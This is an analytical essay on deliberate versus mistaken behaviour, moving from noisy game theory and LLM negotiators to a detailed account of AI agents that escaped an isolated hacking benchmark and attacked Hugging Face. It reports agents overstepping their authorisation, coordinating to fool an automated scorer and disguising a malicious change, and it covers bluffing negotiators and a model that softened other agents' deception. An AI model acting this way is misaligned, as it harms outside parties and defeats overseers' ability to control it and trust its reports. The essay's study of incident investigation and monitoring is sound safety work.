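
A partner who always defects averages 5g + (1 − g), which is no more than 3 when g is at most one half, so one third is the stricter limit. The calculation assumes the partner cares about the next round as much as the current one. When two players both forgive one defection in three, a mistake disrupts cooperation for three rounds on average. If each makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, they average about 2.97 instead of 2.25.

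A deliberate cheat can exploit a player who forgives more than a third of defections. Against someone who forgives half, a cheat who defects every other round averages 3.25 and leaves the victim with 2. Against someone who forgives a third, the cheat averages exactly 3, the same as for honest cooperation, so he has no incentive to cheat. If he cheats anyway, the victim still averages only 2.17.

A cheat can also hide among honest mistakes by defecting less often. If honest partners defect by mistake in 1% of rounds, about 8% of them will defect three or more times in 100 rounds, so three defections don't prove much. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, found that the most forgiving strategies usually do best when there are errors, but are also easier to exploit.

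Another remedy is contrition. A contrite player who has defected by mistake accepts the retaliation and doesn't hit back, so cooperation returns after two rounds. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared contrition with generosity in tournaments and in ecological simulations, where successful strategies become more common. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players hadn't adapted to errors, but contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly when they had.

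A cheat can't exploit a contrite player, because a contrite player still punishes every unprovoked defection. Someone who defects on purpose and then accepts the punishment gets 5 + 0 points over two rounds, instead of the 3 + 3 they would get by cooperating. But contrition works only if the player who made the mistake knows they made it. If Bob misread Ann's cooperation as a defection, Ann sees his retaliation as unprovoked and defects in return. Players may also know about their own accidents and not disclose them, as the AI models in Payne's crisis games did.

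Mahadew and Shock simulated agents (not language models) that estimated what their partner had intended. The agents knew the error rate and used Bayes' rule after each move. If 5% of moves go wrong, an agent that was 99% sure its partner would choose to cooperate should put the probability that a defection was an error at 84%. An agent that was 95% sure should consider error and intent equally likely.

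Against tit-for-tat, these agents did better than agents that took every move at face value, but the advantage disappeared when errors reached 25%. Against copies of themselves, they cooperated more than the simpler agents when 5% of moves went wrong, but their cooperation collapsed to a quarter of all rounds as the error rate rose from 10% to 15%. By then each agent had good reason to expect hostility, and its retaliation gave the other agent good reason to expect it too. So even correct reasoning about intent can destroy cooperation if both sides start out suspicious enough.

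### Price wars that nobody caused

Sometimes a group has to punish a bad outcome even though it knows the cause was bad luck. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members agree to limit output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output, so a low price could mean that a rival secretly overproduced or that customers bought less. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period.

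In equilibrium nobody cheats, and the firms know this because each can work out what the others will do. Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. Suppose each firm earns 10 a week while the cartel holds and 4 a week during a ten-week price war, and weak demand starts a war after 2.5% of normal weeks. A firm that overproduces earns an extra 1 that week but doubles the chance of a war to 5%. Its expected loss is

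2.5% × 10 weeks × 6 = 1.5

so cheating doesn't pay. If the firms agreed to overlook every low price that they believed nobody had caused, the expected loss would be zero and each firm would take the extra 1. They have to fight a war about once a year over something they all correctly regard as an accident, and it lowers their average profit from 10 to 8.8.

The profits here are invented, but the 2.5% and the ten weeks come from an illustration by Green and Porter. Both figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, an industry that Green and Porter think fits the model well.

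An outsider such as a regulator can easily mistake these price wars for a sign that the cartel is falling apart, and may leave it alone even though the wars hold it together. The model applies only where firms can't observe each other's sales accurately and can't punish one suspect without hurting everyone. Firms that could check each other's books would not need to punish each other for bad luck.

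### Keeping a rival guessing about weapons

A country may also benefit from leaving a rival unsure what weapons it has. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) modelled a big power deciding whether to attack a small one that may have secretly acquired weapons of mass destruction. The small power can let in inspectors, who never make mistakes. There is a slight chance that its leader is "crazy", meaning he might, for example, share the weapons with terrorists.

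The big power may be a dove that never wants to attack, a hawk that attacks even if the small power is armed, or an opportunist that attacks only if it expects little resistance. In one example, an opportunist would gain 2 from attacking but lose 10 if it met these weapons. If it leaves an armed country alone, it loses 2 if the leader is normal and 40 if he is crazy. It believes 34 of 100 such countries are unarmed, 58 are armed with a normal leader and 8 are armed with a crazy one.

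| What the opportunist learns | Payoff from attacking | Payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 − 0.66 × 10 = −4.60 | −(0.58 × 2 + 0.08 × 40) = −4.36 |
| The country is unarmed | 2 | 0 |
| The country is armed, which it takes as a sign of a crazy leader | 2 − 10 = −8 | −40 |

The opportunist holds back only in the first row, so the small power keeps its secret whether or not it has weapons. Ambiguity is therefore an equilibrium when average armed countries are dangerous enough to deter opportunists, but a crazy armed leader is so dangerous that opportunists would rather attack him. This equilibrium also depends on the big power treating a display of weapons as a sign of craziness. Baliga and Sjöström defend this by arguing that a crazy leader has more to gain from showing his weapons. Their model has another equilibrium in which armed countries reveal their weapons and nobody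 takes this as a sign of craziness.

When weapons are expensive enough, ambiguity about whether a small power is armed makes a normal leader there less likely to acquire them, since the doubt already gives him some protection. All types of big power can then be better off not knowing. When weapons are cheap, some opportunistic big powers would rather have inspections, and demanding them makes the small power certain to try to arm.

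The drawback of ambiguity is that some attackers guess wrong. In the first row, 66 of the 100 countries are armed, but an opportunist that would gain 3 instead of 2 would still attack. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but he refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies. The American-led coalition invaded anyway in 2003.

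### Language models as negotiators

Experiments with language-model agents show both tactical and confused bargaining. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini sometimes made large but poorly placed concessions, and GPT-4o-mini became more volatile when researchers withheld market facts. That volatility seems to result more from poor information than from tactics. But some models, especially o4-mini, invented better offers from elsewhere, a familiar bluff.

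*EvoEmo* (2025) used an evolutionary process to select sellers for their payoff, such as the final sale price. The successful sellers put emotional pressure on buyers and mildly deceived them, which *EvoEmo* calls "not a random failure". Nobody had asked for these tactics, but the process favored them for their effect, so they were deliberate in the sense that applies to a machine.

In the buying and selling game of *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), buyers did not know where a seller's behaviour came from. One of the assigned personalities often relied on emotional appeals or unpredictable offers. Agents explained one reply by saying that the appeal "seems like a negotiation tactic", and another by saying that the emotion suggested the offer was "truly their bottom line". These examples show that agents consider both explanations, but they don't show that agents can tell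 which is correct.

Understanding a partner may not lead to a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side valued. The agents used this information accurately and early in their reasoning, but it didn't reliably improve their results. The opening offers largely determined the final agreements. When agents had to state what they wanted in return for each concession, their individual turns looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient.

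### Whether language models can identify an erratic partner

In repeated games, an explanation can change how a language model responds to a defection. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4, now an old model, mostly kept defecting after its partner defected once. When the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began cooperating again in round 3.

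In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), language models played against 240 classical strategies and detected a switch in strategy within a few rounds. But detecting a switch doesn't reveal whether the partner changed strategy on purpose or because of a fault.

Das and Dube (2026) ran the most direct test in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*. They had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds each, 50 against each of five fixed opponents. One opponent always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, one played tit-for-tat, and one cooperated until the model first defected and then defected forever. The model saw only the last ten rounds. After each sentence of its reasoning, the researchers asked it what kind of opponent it faced and what it would do.

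The model identified the random opponent only 26% of the time, when blind guessing among five options would give 20%. These errors barely hurt its play, because defecting is the best reply to random play and the model already preferred to defect when unsure. It chose the best action with an average probability of 87%. Even a correct identification wouldn't have shown why the opponent was random, since the test didn't distinguish an opponent that randomises on purpose from one that is broken.

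Misreading tit-for-tat hurt the model's results more. The model misidentified the opponent at the end of almost half of those rounds, and in 94.6% of these cases it had abandoned a correct answer from earlier in its reasoning. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player who always defects, and kept defecting when cooperation would have earned a higher payoff. It also expressed less confusion as the games went on, whether or not it had identified the opponent correctly.

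These results come from one fairly small model, and minor changes in presentation can alter how models play. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models that did better in English often did worse in Vietnamese, and vice versa. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) therefore proposes keeping the game fixed while varying the agents' personas, the wording of the rules and the format of their memory.

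Das and Dube also point out that some of the misreadings weren't errors of reasoning. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat and permanent defection look identical, so a player has to change its own behaviour to tell them apart. With the payoffs used above and 20 rounds left, cooperating twice lowers the player's total by 2 if the opponent always defects. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, continued cooperation earns 0 in the first round and 3 in each of the other 19, for a total of 57, compared with 20 for continued defection. Trying cooperation is therefore worthwhile if the chance of tit-for-tat is above 2/39, or about 5%.

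## Investigating AI incidents and choosing a response

Unlike a negotiator with an erratic partner, the developer of an AI agent can change the agent. The right change depends on why the agent misbehaved, as in the example of the agent that deletes its monitoring code. A confused agent needs clearer instructions, better estimates of the harm it could do and tighter limits. If the agent misbehaved on purpose, clearer instructions may only teach it what people check. The developer has to change whatever in its training rewarded such behaviour instead, and shouldn't trust the agent's own account of what it did.

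Choosing the wrong remedy causes problems whether the behavior was deliberate or miscalibrated. Retraining a confused agent, for example, may leave it confused and also make it refuse work that its users need. Many incidents have more than one cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of cause: factors in the system, such as its training data; factors in its surroundings, such as malicious text that it reads; and errors of understanding, such as misreading a request. All three seem to have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

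### The attack and the investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

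OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

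OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected its data. On 20 July, it found evidence that its agents might be responsible. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation.

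None of this shows what the agents were trying to do. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the planned two. They could examine seven agreed questions, including how the agents reasoned and whether they worked together or hid their actions. They could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

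The extra visits gave the investigators much more complete evidence. After the first visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. By the third visit, they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and could trace more than 90% of the activity on the message board. Some of the records were unreliable.

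### What the agents wanted

OpenAI's technical report describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly looking for information about an automated scorer, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had not used the intended weakness.

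The right remedy depends on the agents' goal. If they had only been trying to get the answers, locking the answers away would have removed their reason to attack. But an agent trying to fool a scorer may attack anything that could reveal how the scorer works.

To check the motive, the investigators had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other runs, and 66 in gaining useful passwords or computing resources. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other runs for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two main motives overlap because a record of another run might also reveal how the scorer worked.

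The agents' cooperation is harder to explain as a mistake, because random slips would not add up to days of organised work towards the same end. One agent sent its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and much more of its computing budget left. The newcomer then handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results could help the others.

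The 700 attackers are not 700 independent cases, since nearly all were copies of one model reading the same message board. Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in, but that rate may reflect the board's influence more than what each agent would have done alone.

The tasks themselves provide another clue. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore

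(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as any other task. An agent that wants to pass has the most reason to cheat when it can't succeed honestly, whereas a simple malfunction has no obvious reason to favour those tasks. But agents probably also spent longer on them, and OpenAI found that agents which reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board. Some of the difference may therefore come from having more time to find it.

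### What the agents knew

The agents had instructions to use only the intended weakness. The investigators checked between 10 and 30 transcripts to see whether agents understood that they were going beyond this, and the agents often said so in their reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that had concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of its task.

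A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and a third vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. The third agent had also found the passwords used in the attack. It could evidently recognise and respect a limit, so a general failure to understand rules doesn't explain its behaviour.

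The agents may still have been confused about whom to obey. They may have taken other agents' requests as instructions, and OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents in some settings. This could explain why an agent joined in so readily, but not why one would join after writing that the user had not authorised the attack.

### A deliberate plan based on a mistake

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any check on how they obtained the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated on the first night. They cheated deliberately, but they attacked another company largely because they misjudged what it would take to get away with it.

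The agents' mistake was reasonable. In the online comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader pointed out that ExploitGym's public code does penalise agents that first see the flag in an unintended way. Another reader, who had accused the agents of inventing the check, withdrew the accusation.

Correcting the false belief would probably have prevented much of the attack, but not the cheating. The table compares this correction with other possible remedies. The effects it lists are inferences from the two reports, since nobody has rerun the incident with these changes.

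| Change | Probable effect on the attack | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Tell agents that nobody checks how they got the flag | Removes their main reason for it | Agents pass by submitting generated flags |
| Remove the impossible tasks | Leaves far fewer agents with a reason to cheat | The same readiness to cheat on the next impossible task |
| Block the route to the internet | Prevents it, unless there is another route | Agents that look for another route |
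| Stop rewarding cheating in training | Weakens the wish to cheat, if it works | Any cheating that the new training misses |

There is good evidence that training was part of the problem. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that it had sometimes rewarded them for breaking out of their limits. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the software had no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator's rights, changed the time and earned the reward. Such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

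OpenAI nevertheless calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, long runs and messages between agents. The combination may have been rare, but OpenAI says it can't make sure every training problem has an intended solution, and it wants its agents to work for long periods. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the company's report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, and argues that the company is wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic. The findings about training support that argument, because they describe a learned tendency that could show up in quite different circumstances.

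### How independent was the investigation?

Readers' main complaint about the investigation was that OpenAI controlled too much of it. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions, could remove any non-public information, and gave feedback on the report's emphasis and tone. One commenter argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. Another replied that OpenAI had at least invited the investigators back twice when the first data was inadequate.

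Wijk and colleagues acknowledge some of this pressure. They wrote that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. The published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it less likely that the company suppressed the main story. Its control over the questions is a more serious problem, because a report can be accurate about everything it covers and still leave out how the behaviour arose.

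The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's software with a harmless description. The first Sol-based reviewer did not make the deception clear, and a second said the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators had no evidence that either reviewer understated the deception on purpose, but they couldn't rule out that Sol misled them elsewhere.

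This weakens some conclusions more than others. The investigators could read for themselves the passages in which agents admitted going beyond their task. But their finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks, depends on Sol not having missed or excused such attempts in transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens.

They also couldn't run the main research model, so they couldn't test counterfactuals, such as whether agents would still have attacked if they had known how the scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models, recreate similar situations and search the training data. METR expects such a full investigation to take weeks or months.

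### Counting incidents from public reports

Most investigators have far less access than six days inside a company. For *Scheming in the wild*, Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London collected 3,391,950 posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. An AI model picked out 183,420 that might describe an AI system acting deceptively or against its user's wishes. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each of these from 0 to 9.

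A score of 5 means that a post contains clear evidence, such as a screenshot, and that an innocent explanation is less plausible than one related to scheming, even if the evidence is partial or the act minor. The researchers instructed Claude to assume an ordinary error by default and to choose the lower score when it hesitated between two. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

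| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the incidents only just qualified. Requiring a score of 6 would have cut the total from 698 to 182. The number of incidents a month rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while the number of posts that passed the first filter grew by a factor of only 1.7. The rise in incidents could reflect more misbehaviour, wider use of agents or better evidence from the people posting, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

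The default also allowed in some cases that look like plain mistakes. In one, a Google coding agent misinterpreted a request to clear a cache and deleted everything on a user's drive. This could still count because the researchers include acts that go against a user's wishes even if the AI system hides nothing. In the only incident to score 8, an agent acted purposefully but openly, publishing a blog post that attacked the person who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The figure of 698 is therefore not a count of AI systems caught secretly pursuing their own goals.

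On 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with those of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. This suggests the scoring is consistent, but Claude and the experts used the same rules and saw the same screenshots, so they could all have misjudged an agent's intentions in the same way.

### Seeing intent everywhere, or nowhere

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, warns against reading too much into such cases. It compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers tended to see human traits in the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and had too little theory. The trainers of a chimpanzee called Nim thought he was forming sentences, until they reviewed the videotapes and saw that he was often copying signs his teacher had just made.

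An angry user who trusts a chatbot's confession may be making a similar mistake. In one of the 698 incidents, a coding agent that had faked a repair said it did so "so you'd stop being angry". The fake repair is good evidence that something was wrong, but the confession adds little because a sycophantic model may repeat an accusation back to the user.

The opposite danger is that overseers routinely excuse deliberate behavior as confusion. Suppose 100 unclear incidents each have a 30% chance of being deliberate. "Error" is the best guess for any one of them, but an overseer who records "error" 100 times will report no deliberate incidents when there were probably about 30. It would be better to record the 30% each time and add up the probabilities.

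An overseer who blames confusion should say what would prove this wrong. If unclear instructions caused the behaviour, clearer ones should mostly stop it. Suppose the behaviour returns after such a repair in 10% of cases of confusion and 60% of deliberate cases. Its return would then multiply the odds that it was deliberate by six, raising a 30% probability to 72%. Developers can notice a recurrence only if they keep track of earlier incidents and repairs. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically, and The Decoder reports that METR has already documented 44 in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

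### How far to trust written reasoning

The case against the Hugging Face agents relies heavily on what they wrote before they acted. This is better evidence than a later confession because no user had yet accused them of anything. The agents tried hard to fool the automated scorer, but the investigators found no sign that they altered their reasoning to do so. If an agent writes that it is breaking the rules and doesn't seem to consider who might read this, it is probably being sincere.

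Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence of confusion than an admission is of intent. Suppose 60% of agents that knowingly break a rule admit it in their reasoning, while 2% of confused agents appear to. If intent and confusion are equally likely at first, an admission raises the probability of intent to 97%. The lack of one lowers it only to 29%, because 40% of agents that knowingly break a rule don't admit it.

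Training can remove even this much evidence. If a developer punishes admissions but keeps rewarding successful cheating, a model may learn to cheat without writing about it. If only 5% of models that knowingly broke a rule then admitted it, the absence of an admission would lower the probability that a violation was deliberate only from 50% to 49%. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called this combination the classic bad form of training on a model's reasoning, but thought that rewarding a model for writing clearly, in a separate phase of training, would be much safer.

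Some of the reasoning is already hard to read, and the investigators marked places where they weren't sure what the agent had meant. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 passages of reasoning word for word, so they had to paraphrase the rest. The same commenter thought the reasoning was becoming harder for people to read but was still reasonably clear. Another worried that with thousands of agents, no single transcript would show that they were working together, and that AI systems summarising the transcripts might present the agents too favourably, as Sol had.

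OpenAI is now extending automated monitoring of written reasoning to training and testing. It claims that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. Future agents may write less openly, which would make them harder to catch.

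### Responses that suit both causes

An overseer has to act before an investigation is finished, so it helps to start with measures that work whether the agent is confused or acting on purpose, such as pausing it. A short pause usually does little harm compared with letting an attack continue, so by the threshold rule for military crises, even a small chance that the agent is acting deliberately can justify one. OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind. Its staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert from its monitors is a false alarm. The people in charge of a running system can reasonably treat doubtful cases as dangerous, even if a researcher counting incidents would reasonably treat the same cases as errors.

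But OpenAI's earlier pause that July had helped only briefly. Wijk and colleagues recount that on 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in a service the agents used to install software. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations, dealt with the weakness that had given agents control of the service, and switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages agents had been leaving each other there. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the following afternoon new agents were exchanging messages through the same service. The pause had given OpenAI time to repair the software, but the new agents had the same training and many had impossible tasks, so they had the same reasons to look for a way around the rules.

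The second pause went much further. OpenAI began shutting down ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it. OpenAI told the investigators that it had also locked the model away, even from its own researchers. This protects people whatever the cause was, but it also prevents the experiments most likely to reveal the cause. Keeping a copy that a few investigators could run in a sealed environment would make those experiments possible, but the environment would have to be much more secure than the one the agents escaped from.

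Narrower permissions also help in both cases, but they have to be much stronger against agents that are looking for gaps. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of finding a way past a barrier. A single agent will probably fail. If 700 agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ = 99.9%

and that agent can tell the others. Copies of one model probably overlook the same things, which lowers the figure, but sharing what they find raises it again. OpenAI is therefore adding several separate barriers and cutting off most of its research systems from the internet. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

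Clearer instructions may also restrain an agent that is misbehaving on purpose. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its coding product could reduce agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task more than a hundredfold. The agents in July already knew they were out of bounds, so the instructions can't have worked only by removing confusion. But OpenAI changed both the software and the instructions, so the result doesn't show which made the difference. The same reduction in July would still have left about 7 of the 700 attackers, and it took only one agent to set up the main message board.

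The harder decision is when to restart. When OpenAI announced its findings, it wrote that it would keep its safeguards ahead of the risks, "including pacing capabilities when needed". A test would be a better condition for restarting than a date, since a date can't show whether OpenAI has done this. Testers would give the retrained agents impossible tasks they haven't seen before, in a sealed environment with an apparent way out, and see whether they report that the tasks are impossible or look for the exit.
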